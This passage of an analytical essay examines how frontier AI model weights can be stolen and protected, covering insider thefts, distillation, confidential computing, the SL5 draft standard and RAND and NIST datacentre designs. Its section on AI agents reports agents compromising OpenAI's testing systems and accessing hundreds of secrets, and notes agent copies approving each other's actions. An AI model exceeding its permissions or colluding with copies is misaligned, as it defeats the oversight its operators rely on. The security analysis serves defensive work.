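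The Wire China reports that Google's security staff learned of Ding's activities in Beijing from a tip on 29 December 2023, and then found the uploads in the activity logs of his work laptop. The evidence had been in Google's records for up to 19 months.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft counts stood. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a sentence of one year less a day and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding was already appealing when the US State Department sanctioned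 his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Memory encryption would have made no difference to the theft, because Google wanted its engineers to read these documents, and an engineer can copy whatever is readable on their screen. Blocking uploads to personal accounts or watching the logs more closely would have been far more useful. The judge found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

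The answer might have been different for model weights. Almost nobody needs to read weights the way an engineer reads a design document, so a company can keep them encrypted everywhere except inside a TEE. To steal them, an employee with Ding's level of access would then have to alter the approved software or the key-release policy, which is harder and more conspicuous. But researchers who train and debug models often need direct access to the weights, and every exception the company makes for them gives an insider another way to reach the weights.

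Design documents could also help someone attack the hardware. A chipmaker's employee may be able to read secret GPU designs as easily as Ding read Google's documents.

Insiders can also steal information by secretly recording conversations. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* that in October 2026 researchers called for tighter controls on staff access to sensitive information in response to an alleged attempt at covert recording at OpenAI.

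### Bribed support staff

Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, pays outside companies to answer customers' questions. One of them, TaskUs, employed support agents in India. According to Fortune (2025), a lawsuit alleges that one of these agents began taking customers' Social Security numbers and bank details in September 2024 and agreed to sell them to hackers, who used the data to impersonate Coinbase staff.

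TaskUs told Fortune (2025) that it had identified two people who took data illegally. The company believes a much broader criminal campaign recruited them and also affected other companies serving Coinbase. According to Fortune, low wages made the agents susceptible to bribes.

CryptoSlate's *Coinbase delayed revealing data breach that may cost up to $400M* reports that the breach affected at least 69,461 customers. In May 2025 the criminals demanded $20 million, which Coinbase refused to pay. A former Coinbase agent was arrested in India that December, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

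Coinbase's security monitoring partly worked. Security Affairs' *Coinbase disclosed a data breach after an extortion attempt* quotes a regulatory filing in which the company says it had detected support staff opening records without a business reason and had dismissed them immediately. It concluded that these incidents belonged to a single campaign only after receiving the extortion email, when the data had already been taken.

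Hardware confidentiality could not have stopped this theft. Support agents had to see customers' records to do their jobs, so Coinbase's systems decrypted the records and displayed them. The same problem would arise at an AI company that processes medical records inside a TEE but lets support staff open a conversation when a hospital reports a fault. To prevent this, the company would have to show staff much less of the conversations, or none of them, and accept that some faults would take longer to fix.

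A more secure processor would not have made the support agents more expensive to bribe. The public accounts don't include how much the agents received, but the criminals evidently thought that records obtained this way could bring in $20 million.

### Copying a model through its answers

Someone who wants a model's capabilities does not necessarily need its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model, collects the answers and trains another model to give similar ones. If the strong model also shows its reasoning, the developer can train on that too. A company may legitimately distill its own models, for example to make a smaller and cheaper version.

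In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, these companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, in breach of the American companies' terms of use.

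The requests went through ordinary channels, some directly to the model companies and others through cloud providers or resellers that hide the customer's identity. The agencies also describe a grey market of intermediaries that get around geographic restrictions, and teams of developers that shared premium subscriptions. If one channel was blocked, the software switched to another.

Hardware confidentiality has no effect on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. The weights can stay encrypted in memory and every attestation report can be accurate, and the service will still send its answers to paying customers. Distillation can be cheap. At $15 per million tokens, a common price in 2025 for a strong model's output, a billion tokens cost $15,000. The developer must still pay for computers to train on, and needs a capable model to start from.

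Distillation gives the developer a different model that imitates some of the original's abilities, so the owner loses less than if the weights were stolen. The imitation may lack skills that the prompts didn't cover. A thief with the weights gets all of the model's abilities at once and can remove its safety training, without sending the owner any suspicious requests.

The agencies' account is probably more reliable in outline than in detail. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, while R1 came out early that year. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. These problems make it hard to judge how much distillation contributed to each Chinese model, though they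 don't refute the main accusation.

The agencies recommend looking for suspicious prompts and accounts, sharing information between companies, and subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers. Altered answers could harm a customer whom the provider wrongly suspects. The agencies also say that some distillers already test answer quality to detect such measures.

Looking for suspicious prompts also conflicts with one of the main uses of hardware confidentiality. A hospital wants its prompts hidden from the AI company, but a company that can't read prompts can't search them for signs of distillation. It can still watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, or for a single subscription with as much traffic as a whole business. It could also run a detector inside the TEE that reports only a warning, if customers can check what the detector sends out.

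### AI agents with internal access

An insider is usually a person whose job provides access that an outsider would have to steal. An AI agent, a program in which a model carries out tasks by running commands and using other software, has the same kind of access once a company gives it accounts, passwords or permission to change code. If the agent misuses this access, its requests still come from an authorised account, so access controls may not block them.

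In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that experimental agents had compromised its own testing infrastructure weeks before its agents were involved in a breach of Hugging Face (International Business Times, *OpenAI Reveals AI Agents Turned on Its Own Testing Environment*, 2026). A later International Business Times article, *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026), adds that agents got into OpenAI's systems and accessed hundreds of stored secrets.

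Hardware confidentiality depends heavily on protecting stored secrets, because passwords control the services around the TEE. An agent that found the key broker's administrator password could presumably change which software may receive the model key. The hardware, working as designed, would then release the weights to the wrong program.

Attestation also does little to protect against an agent that misbehaves inside the TEE. The measurement can still match, as it can when approved code has a bug, but the misbehaviour comes from the model's decisions, so there may be no faulty line of code to fix.

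Agents differ from human insiders in that nobody has to bribe them, and they may exceed their permissions during an ordinary task. Companies can also run thousands of copies of one model, and the copies are likely to make similar mistakes. Rules such as two-person control assume two people who can disagree. Such safeguards are weaker when one agent checks another, since a second copy may approve whatever the first proposes.

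How well hardware confidentiality protects model weights from an AI agent depends on the agent's permissions. If the agent cannot change the approved software, the key-release policy or the passwords that protect them, hardware confidentiality would hinder it about as much as it would hinder an employee. If it can, the encryption adds very little protection. AI companies increasingly use agents to write and maintain their software, so keeping agents away from those permissions will take deliberate effort.

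### Thefts missing from the public record

These cases are a small selection from an unknown number of thefts, and how they came to light affects which kinds of theft they include. They therefore don't establish that hardware confidentiality prevents one theft in four.

The miqu leaker posted the model publicly. Storm-0558 triggered a customer's alarm that few other customers could have built. Google heard about Ding because of his other business, and the criminals who bribed Coinbase's support agents wrote to the company asking for money. A spy who copied a model's weights and ran them privately might have triggered an alarm, but would have given the owner none of the other signals.

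Uneven disclosure can greatly distort the public record. Suppose there are ten careless leaks and ten thefts by intelligence agencies, and eight of the leaks become public but only one of the agency thefts does. Leaks would then make up eight of the nine known cases, although the two kinds of incident are equally common. The kinds of attacker that worry AI companies most are probably also the ones most often missing from the record.

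The public record also leaves out thefts that encryption defeated. An employee who copies an encrypted model and finds it useless has no reason to tell anyone, and the owner may never know about the attempt, so the record can't show how often encryption has worked.

Companies also choose what to disclose and when. CryptoSlate, citing a Reuters investigation, reports that Coinbase knew of the data theft as early as January 2025 but waited until 14 May to notify regulators and users. Coinbase said in its filing, however, that it had already warned customers whose information might have been exposed. Mensch did not name the customer in his statement about miqu, so outsiders cannot ask what safeguards that customer had.

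In September 2023, Microsoft published its crash-dump theory as the most probable explanation, and soon afterwards realised that it had no evidence of a dump containing the key. It corrected the article only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Cyber Safety Review Board. For six months, customers who relied on the article could reasonably have believed that Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw. Most incidents get no such independent review, so similar errors elsewhere could easily go uncorrected.

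Even an honest company cannot always establish what happened. Microsoft lacked the logs to determine when the key left its systems, and the published start date of the email intrusion, 15 May, partly reflects a policy of keeping certain logs for 30 days. The Board recommends keeping records of access to signing keys for as long as a key is in use and for at least two years afterwards. The same practice would suit model keys, since an owner who discovers a theft late will want to know who had access when it happened.

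None of these incidents tested whether frontier weights are safe in a fully confidential deployment, with encrypted storage, an attested CPU and GPU, and a separate authority for key release. There may be no public case that did, which could mean that such deployments are rare, that thieves have found easier targets, or that a theft has gone unnoticed. Microsoft's signing service now runs in confidential virtual machines and is an obvious target for a capable state, but it protects small keys, so its record so far is weak evidence of how well a server full of GPUs would resist attack.

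## What governance adds around the hardware

Encrypting a model's weights changes which people a company has to trust. The company no longer has to trust everyone who can read the server's disk or memory, but it does have to trust the people who build the program that decrypts the weights, the people who approve that program, and the people who decide which machines get the key. Any of them could leak the weights even if every chip works as intended.

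### Who can decrypt the weights in a confidential design

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, is a reference design for running a model on a cloud provider's servers without showing the provider the model's weights or customers' prompts. In a companion post, Anthropic calls the work "just a sketch" of its research and says it is too soon to predict what features might result.

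The design consists of a service that runs the model inside a TEE, a procedure that encrypts the weights beforehand, and an environment in which developers write and build the program for the TEE. That program is only a loader. It fetches the encrypted weights, obtains the key by attestation, much as in NIST's workflow, and runs the model. Anyone who obtained a copy of the loader could take it apart, so it contains no secrets, and the owner can publish its source code. The same loader can serve many models and rarely needs to change. This helps governance a good deal, because the people who approve new code have fewer changes to review and can read each one more carefully.

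Whoever compiles the loader can add malicious code that isn't in the source, so reading the source code is not enough. The best remedy is a reproducible build, a process that produces exactly the same file on any computer. The model owner, the cloud provider and the customer can then each build the loader and compare results. This comparison won't reveal tampering if they all use the same sabotaged compiler, since their files will still match. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 security talk which showed that developers of SGX programs were downloading build tools over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced the tools.

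The key management system can run in one of three places. The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient, because it can often check attestation reports already. But an intruder who takes over the model owner's administrator account could add themselves to the access policy with one edit and decrypt the weights, and the provider could in principle do the same. An owner who runs the key system on their own machine avoids the cloud account, but has to build the system securely, connect it to an outside network and write the code that checks attestation. The key system can also run inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves the TEE. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels in effect require this. It is awkward in practice because some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the key system would lose its keys if it stopped.

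The design includes a warning that anyone allowed to edit the key-release policy can in effect decrypt the weights, even if they have never requested a key. An owner counting the people who can read the model should therefore include these editors and anyone who can reset an editor's password. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every decryption and, for especially risky models, keeping the key system disconnected until someone needs to load the model.

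Some companies are trying to standardise the policy. OPAQUE has proposed an open format, the Weight Custody Manifest, that ties weights to approved hardware. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the format's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips. A common format would make policies easier to check, but somebody would still have to decide which hardware to approve.

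### Systemic and introduced risks

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide risks by their source. A systemic risk is a weakness already present in a component the owner relies on, such as a processor flaw, a backdoor planted at a supplier, or a weak encryption algorithm. An introduced risk comes from how the owner designs, builds or configures the system. Examples are a TEE left in debug mode, a key used for too many copies of the model, and a release policy that still accepts an old, vulnerable program.

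Dividing risks into systemic and introduced shows who can act on them. The owner can respond to a systemic risk by installing patches quickly and, at SL5, by employing experts to look for unknown flaws in the components. The owner created the introduced risks and can remove them if a review or a red team finds them first.

The distinction between systemic and introduced risks is not always clear. TDXRay, which recovers prompts from memory accesses, seems systemic to a customer who has just bought a confidential virtual machine. Intel and AMD say that software developers should prevent it, which makes it an introduced risk. A systemic flaw can also become an introduced one if the owner's policy keeps accepting unpatched machines after a patch is available.

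The design covers only inference, the running of a finished model. If training staff keep an unencrypted backup, a thief can steal that and bypass the design's protections. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying the unencrypted copy once the encrypted one is ready or training the model inside a TEE too. Even an encrypted copy is worth guarding, because a thief can keep it and wait for the key to leak or the encryption to fail.

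### What the SL5 standard requires

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose technical members include security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and datacentre providers, is writing a fuller set of rules. It published draft 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) in March. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. It adds requirements to SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and leaves many ordinary controls to later versions.

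The adversary is RAND's OC5, the most capable states. The main intended user is a company close to automating its own AI research, whose most valuable model is used mostly inside the company. Such a company would run an internal network with no outside connection. Isolated areas of that network, called Weight Enclaves, would contain every system that handles the weights. A Weight Enclave is a group of machines in one building, not an SGX enclave on a chip. Most research would take place in the wider internal network.

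#### Signed code

Attestation proves which program started, but not that anyone checked that program properly. The standard allows only programs on an approved list inside a Weight Enclave, and developers must test and sign each one before it goes in. It also bans interactive coding there, so a researcher cannot type commands on a machine that holds the weights.

The AI chips themselves must run only signed code, including the small routines that make up a calculation. Signing each routine separately is not enough, because routines that are harmless alone can be dangerous in combination. Suppose one signed routine copies data from one part of the chip's memory to another, and a second sends results to the host. A hostile host could use the first to copy the weights and the second to send itself the copy. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack. They suggest firmware that permits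 only an approved order of routines, or larger routines that experts have checked as a whole. They are unsure whether either is practical for training or for research into how models work.

#### Two-person control

A processor cannot stop a single authorised administrator from changing the key-release policy. The standard requires two people to authorise sensitive operations on the weights or their keys, and one of them must hold the highest level of clearance. Companies can enforce this with approval software or by splitting a key so that each person holds a half that is useless alone. Splitting the key is safer because whoever administers the approval software may be able to approve operations alone.

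#### Graded vetting

Hardware cannot distinguish an honest administrator from a bribed one, so the standard requires the company to screen its staff. Every job has a sensitivity level, from SenL-1 for ordinary office access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. Everyone completes a disclosure form modelled on the US government's security clearance form. At the top two levels, investigators also interview the candidate and their referees. The company rescreens people every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5.

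The obligations increase with the level. People at SenL-3 must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at SenL-4 must also announce their travel, and custodians accept restrictions that continue after they leave.

Thiergart and colleagues describe private vetting as inherently limited and say that companies may need classified contracts, information from government, or new laws. A private employer can use only information it may lawfully obtain, and presumably cannot ask an intelligence agency what it knows about an applicant. This gap is serious because large intelligence services have decades of practice in placing or recruiting employees inside organisations they target.

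#### Guarded and shielded rooms

The interposer attacks on server memory all require physical access to the machine. The standard requires every machine on the internal network, including staff workstations, to be kept inside a Red Zone, a room built to US government rules for handling intelligence secrets. Its walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, normally without windows. Interlocking doors stop anyone from following an authorised person inside. Only SenL-5 staff may enter without an escort, two of them must be present at all times, and visiting repair workers need continuous supervision.

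An alarm must bring a response within five minutes if secret material is accessible in the room, or fifteen if it is locked away. The DDRop researchers could fit their memory board in minutes, so a guard might arrive too late to stop a fast, well-prepared intruder from installing one. But the owner would know from the alarm to inspect the machines before trusting them again, which they would not learn from an attestation report.

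The rooms also block signals, because computers give off faint radio waves and disturb the power supply in ways that can reveal what they are processing. Racks that hold the most valuable models need 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts the power of a radio signal ten-billionfold. Thiergart and colleagues also want to stop a capable model from deliberately sending messages by varying these emissions. They have not settled whether racks inside an already shielded room need the full specification.

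#### Supply-chain checks

Attestation relies on a secret that the manufacturer put into the chip, so a chip altered at the factory can still pass attestation. Before accepting AI chips, the company must test a sample to confirm that the host cannot read protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. The standard also requires physical inspection of critical parts, for example by X-ray, and checks on suppliers and their developers.

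Sampling works best against a fault that affects a whole batch. If an adversary has tampered with ten chips in a shipment of 10,000, a random sample of 100 will miss all ten about 90% of the time. Even if the sample includes a tampered chip, it is doubtful that the tests would detect it when its maker wanted it to pass.

The standard also treats outside data as a supply, because poisoned training data or a malicious instruction hidden in a file could turn a model against its owner. This data must stay in a separate area until it passes screening. Thiergart and colleagues admit that nobody can yet screen data reliably against a sophisticated adversary.

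#### The chips that the standard needs

Several of these controls depend on chips that protect the weights even from a compromised CPU and a physical attack. Thiergart and colleagues write that current commercial chips fall short. On NVIDIA's Blackwell, memory isolation and code checks depend on the CPU's TEE, the kind of dependence that the TEE.fail researchers exploited. A research design called Ascend-CC removes the CPU from the trusted computing base, but companies can't yet order such chips. Manufacturers need years to add features like these and must have them ready before a design goes to the factory. The draft leaves open whether suitable chips will arrive in time.

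RAND's recommendations for SL4 and SL5 include a TEE that resists physical attack, but Intel, AMD and NVIDIA do not promise one. Until they do, operators have to protect the chip by securing the room it is in.

### How long a theft takes through a narrow link

The last main control is a limit on how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. It addresses attackers who exploit a bug in approved code to get inside the TEE, where the weights are readable. A hardware device enforces the limit on the outbound link, so even an intruder who controls every program in the enclave cannot exceed it.

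Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, which is 8 × 10¹² bits, and the link carries one megabit per second:

*8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 8 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 93 days*

At one gigabit per second, the same theft would take a little over two hours. The slow link can still carry about 31,000 tokens of text per second, at roughly four bytes per token, which is enough for many researchers to read a model's answers. Companies can save more capacity by removing the model's written reasoning from its answers before sending them.

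A thief who compresses each weight from eight bits to four can cut the 93 days to 46. If ten enclaves hold the same model and each has its own link, an intruder who controls all ten can take a tenth of the file from each in about nine days. To stop the theft, the owner has to notice the traffic in that time, and in the Google case the evidence sat in the company's records for up to 19 months. In the SL5 layout, the thief would then still need to get the data out of the company's internal network.

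A limit on transfer speed protects only large secrets. A 256-bit encryption key crosses a one-megabit-per-second link in about a quarter of a millisecond. This weakens the limit when it is used with the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design, which lets the encrypted weights sit in ordinary cloud storage. A thief who has already copied that file needs only the key, which the limit does nothing to contain. An owner who relies on the limit should therefore keep the encrypted file behind it as well, or make very sure that the key cannot leave the TEE.

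The limit does not prevent distillation, which uses the answers the link is meant to carry. It also creates a second route out, because any transfer too big for the link has to travel on an encrypted disk, and each disk needs its own guards and two-person control. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet set a figure for the limit, and they say it works only if the model is much larger than the output people need.

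### Why fewer key holders and two signatures help

Suppose 50 people can each release the model key, and each has an independent 1% chance of being corruptible by money, threats or ideology. The chance that at least one is corruptible is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The same calculation applies to 50 operators who share a blockchain network's key.

If a release needs two people, the adversary needs at least two corruptible holders. To find that probability, one also subtracts the chance that exactly one is corruptible:

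*1 − 0.99⁵⁰ − 50 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴⁹ ≈ 9%*

Reducing the number of key holders helps as well:

| Key holders | At least one corruptible | At least two corruptible |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.4% |

A company that goes from 50 people who can each act alone to ten who must act in pairs reduces the chance of insider abuse about ninetyfold. This requires no new hardware, but someone must be available when a server restarts at night.

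The 1% figure is only illustrative, and each person in a smaller group may attract more attention. If that tripled each holder's chance of being corruptible to 3%, the probability of two corruptible people among ten would be about 3.5%, still well below the 9% for a group of fifty. The calculation also omits another benefit of two-person control. An adversary who has recruited one holder must approach another, whose refusal could expose the plot and the first recruit.

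### Why the cheapest route sets the price

A thief may have to get through several layers on one route, but needs only one route. The cost of the theft is therefore

*the minimum, over all routes, of the summed cost of the layers on that route*

With some invented prices, it is easy to see which improvements matter:

| Route | Layers | At first | Chip twice as hard to defeat | Two code signers as well |
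|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the chip | Reach the rack ($1 million), defeat the hardware ($4 million) | $5 million | $9 million | $9 million |
| Approve malicious code | Bribe one code signer ($300,000) | $300,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Change the key-release policy | Take over one administrator's account ($400,000) | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| **Cheapest route** | | **$300,000** | **$300,000** | **$400,000** |

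Requiring a second code signer raises the cost of the theft only to $400,000, because the attacker can go through the key-release policy instead. If policy changes also require two administrators, that route costs $800,000, and the cheapest route is again through the code signers, at $600,000. Together, these two approval rules double the cost of the theft, whereas the better chip did not change it.

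Encryption is still worth a great deal when it closes the cheapest route to the weights, as it could have done for Mistral's leaked model. If the weights were unencrypted, an attacker could copy the file for perhaps a few thousand dollars. Once encryption has closed that route, further money is probably better spent elsewhere.

### Where independence fails

The calculations about key holders assume that each person's corruption is independent of the others', and the calculation about routes assumes that each layer is a separate obstacle. Real companies easily violate both assumptions.

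The chance that two of the ten key holders, who act in pairs, are corruptible is 0.4%. If there is also a 1% chance that an intruder can take over the approval software and forge both approvals, the total risk rises to about 1.4%. Most of that risk comes from the shared software, so recruiting more honest key holders could not reduce the total below 1%.

Vetting can fail in the same way. If a foreign intelligence service learns how to get one agent through a company's private screening, it can probably get a second one through. Two friends on the same team also aren't fully independent of each other, and neither are a manager and someone whose job depends on that manager.

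Layers of security are no longer independent when a single account controls several of them. An administrator who runs both the code-signing server and the key management system can approve a malicious program and release the key to it, so a thief who bribes that one person gets through both layers. The Pattern Labs and Anthropic design raises the same concern about a cloud administrator's account, which may have access to both the encrypted file and the policy governing its key.

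The SL5 standard deals with this problem most explicitly for network equipment. Links between sites must pass through two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that one company's mistake does not expose the traffic. The devices could still share a fault, since both manufacturers may use the same algorithm. Companies could apply the same idea to people by choosing approvers from different departments, with different managers and separately administered accounts.

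### RAND's design with fewer routes

The SL5 standard keeps much of the flexibility of an ordinary research network and requires every entry point to be guarded. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities that are also meant to reach SL5, but with most of those entry points removed. They would only run models trained elsewhere.

RAND divides the facility into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, links that physically carry data in one direction only. One common kind is an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. An attacker who can send prompts in through such a link gets no reply over it, so ordinary remote control does not work. But answers have to leave through some other link, which could carry weights out too. This is presumably why RAND also wants formally verified protocols between the parts,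 with a mathematical proof that each component follows its specification. Such proofs are realistic only for small components that rarely change.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a slide deck that RAND's Steve Comer presented in March, shows how far this kind of simplification might go. Comer and Young started from the losses they wanted to prevent and cut every step and feature the facility could do without. The resulting facility would have fixed software, no networking, custom equipment, restricted physical deliveries and very few people on site, and it would tolerate delays and interruptions. They concluded that adding controls to general-purpose systems "has limited upside", which directly challenges the SL5 approach, since that is largely a list of extra controls.

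The calculation about routes supports these facilities up to a point. Removing a route is better than making it harder to use, because nobody has to maintain the obstacle. But the weights must come from a training site, where researchers need flexible software and frequent access. If that site is less secure, a determined adversary will steal the weights there, before they reach the facility and its diodes. RAND accepts that the constraints limit general use, and recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It says that companies could build them today with proven technology, but it also calls for detailed design and prototypes, so there is no working example yet to support the claim.

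### NIST's broader and lighter draft

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) covers AI datacentres in general. This NIST draft, SP 800-239, was open for comment from 27 July to 25 September. It divides a datacentre into four zones: computing, data storage, user access, and management. Unlike the SL5 standard, it sets few firm requirements.

The most useful addition concerns the management zone. Each server has a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the machine, change its BIOS settings and install firmware remotely. It runs independently of the operating system and is unaffected when that system is reinstalled. Mior, an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP, needs a modified BIOS. An intruder who takes over the management network might be able to install one remotely, but would still need control of the hypervisor and a suitable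 device in the server.

Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents as insiders, and recommend a technical mechanism that requires human approval for critical actions, such as putting a new model into service. They also recommend confidential computing alongside "zero trust", the practice of checking every request even when it comes from inside the network. For some high-security sites, they mention limiting how fast data can pass through the gateways in and out, as the SL5 standard does.

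They also want operators to detect distillation by logging users' queries and the model's answers, but do not work out how to reconcile this logging with confidential computing, which is meant to hide both from the operators.

| | Thiergart and colleagues | RAND | Guo and Tomlinson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Training, research and internal use | Running finished models | AI datacentres in general |
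| Software near the weights | Changes after testing and signing | Fixed | Changes often |
| Outside connections | None for the internal network | Limited, with one-way links | Internet access through gateways |
| Buildings and staff | Detailed rules | Restricted physical access | Left to separate work |

The last row matters most against a determined adversary. Guo and Tomlinson discuss insiders and tampered hardware as threats, but leave the security of the building, supply chain and staff to a related project. A company that followed only their draft would leave most of the easiest attack routes open.

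### Objections to heavy governance

The obvious objection is that shielded rooms, custom chips and pairs of highly vetted staff are expensive, and the expense recurs. Guo and Tomlinson note that hardware in large AI datacentres fails daily and sometimes hourly. Under the SL5 rules, every repair inside a Red Zone would need two custodians in the room, so a large site could need dozens of custodians just to replace broken parts.

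Supporters reply that the assets are worth it. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, describes an "unprecedented concentration of value" in these buildings. The SL5 standard also applies its strictest rules only to models above a capability threshold that the company sets. That keeps costs down but gives the company a reason to set the threshold high.

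A company may also spend too little on security because others would bear much of the harm from a theft. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington should treat the security of leading AI companies as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. If they are right, there is a good case for public money, and certainly for public help with vetting. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends other measures that no single company can carry out well, including government mapping of supply chains and an incident reporting system.

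Researchers object that the rules would slow them down. People who study a model's internal workings often adjust their experiments every few minutes based on the last result. If interactive coding near the weights were banned, they would have to submit each change for testing and signature. Training across several sites could become impossible, since the sites could exchange large updates only on physical disks. These restrictions could hurt safety research as much as any other kind.

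SL5 proposes moving most experiments out of the Weight Enclaves and onto confined machines on the internal network, where unreviewed code may run. That would suit automated research, in which a model proposes experiments through a narrow link and other machines carry them out, but it does not help someone who needs to inspect the weights themselves. A separate RAND report addresses algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. Researchers carry these in their heads, so encryption can't protect them. If a company tells each team less to prevent leaks, its teams will also repeat each other's mistakes.

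I expect companies to accept such delays only for their most capable models, and only once they believe a state is trying to steal them. By then it may be too late to build the rooms, which is the strongest argument for the Task Force's plan to prepare early and switch on the restrictions later.

Staff have reasons to object, because the vetting covers their private lives, monitoring becomes intensive at the top level, and some restrictions continue after they leave. The draft lists privacy laws in California and Illinois as a possible obstacle to monitoring. It also does not settle how to screen foreign citizens or staff in overseas offices to the same standard as other staff. A company that excluded foreign citizens for this reason would lose many of its best researchers.

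Grading the checks reduces the intrusion, because most employees never need access to the weights and can stay at the lower levels. Cutting the key holders from 50 to ten improves security and also spares 40 people the most intrusive checks. The remaining ten still give up a lot of privacy, and a company should probably compensate them and give them a way to contest a bad report.

I worry most that companies will meet the standard on paper but not in practice. Under the SL5 draft, a company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies that its rooms meet the standard. Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance. Outside auditors would help, but Guo and Tomlinson point out that traditional audits examine a system at one moment, while AI datacentres change continually.

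Privacy promises for AI services show how a written policy can differ from practice. Many providers offer "zero data retention", which means they promise not to keep customers' prompts. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) recounts that in November the security company Dragos reported evidence of privacy failures at several providers, including with requests that customers had marked for zero retention. Customers could not check for themselves whether the promise was kept. After the report, OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, withdrew 125 endpoints from its zero-retention list.

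Datacentres could give outsiders evidence that they follow the rules. Aarne, in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes linking the attestation reports of a datacentre's components with tamper-evident cameras and access logs, and showing the combined proof to third parties. A customer could then check that a server runs the approved software and that nobody has opened its rack since the last inspection. Attestation alone cannot show the second. The cameras would need protection from the datacentre's own staff, and someone independent would have to watch the footage.

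## What threat exercises find and what they miss

An auditor can confirm that a company has a rule, but someone has to try to break in to find out whether the rule works. Design reviews, red-team operations and tabletop exercises each test something different, so a company can do well in one and badly in another.

### Design reviews of AMD and Intel processors

Google rents out confidential virtual machines that run on AMD and Intel processors, so it depends on both manufacturers' claims. Its researchers have reviewed the products together with the manufacturers, who gave them source code and answered their questions.

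*AMD Secure Processor for Confidential Computing Security Review* (Cohen, Forshaw and colleagues, 2022) describes a review, lasting several months, of the security processor in AMD's Milan generation of server chips. The review found 19 issues, all of which AMD fixed (Forshaw, 2022). Several threatened SEV-SNP's Reverse Map Table. An attacker who makes one unauthorised write to the entries that protect the table can rewrite the rest of it and disable all the protections SEV-SNP adds.

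One such write was possible because the firmware set aside one megabyte for certain protected records, while the processor's microcode was written for two. A hostile hypervisor could make the processor write into the second megabyte without the usual check.

*Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) describes Google's nine-month review of Intel TDX 1.0. The reviewers considered 81 possible lines of attack and confirmed 10 flaws. Intel rated the most serious flaw 9.3 out of 10 because it let untrusted code run in the privileged mode that sets up TDX. Before the production release of the processors, Intel fixed nine flaws in its code and the tenth by changing its instructions to BIOS writers.

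TDX 1.5 added live migration, which moves a running confidential virtual machine from one server to another. This lets cloud providers maintain a server without interrupting its customers. But the host handles the virtual machine's encrypted contents during the move, and the new version added almost 35,000 lines of code.

Microsoft reviewed version 1.5 first. Hania, Villard and colleagues (2024) examined 29 lines of attack over four months and reported six vulnerabilities in *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel*. One was a circular dependence between the attestation data and the helper program that manages a migration. A customer could trust the helper only if the data was correct, but during the migration only the helper protected the data. A hostile host could therefore supply its own helper, rewrite the measurements of a malicious virtual machine and receive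 a customer's secrets.

Google reviewed the same version in 2025, after Intel had fixed those flaws, and found five more (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026, *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*). The worst allowed a hostile host to read a customer's memory. The host could interrupt the import of a virtual machine and start a different set-up routine that turned on debugging. That routine failed but left debugging on, and the import then finished without checking the setting again. According to Neowin's *On Windows Patch day, Google helped Intel improve a major security feature*, the review took five months and produced a further 35 weaknesses and suggested improvements.

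| Review | Product | Time | Flaws | Highest score | Left out |
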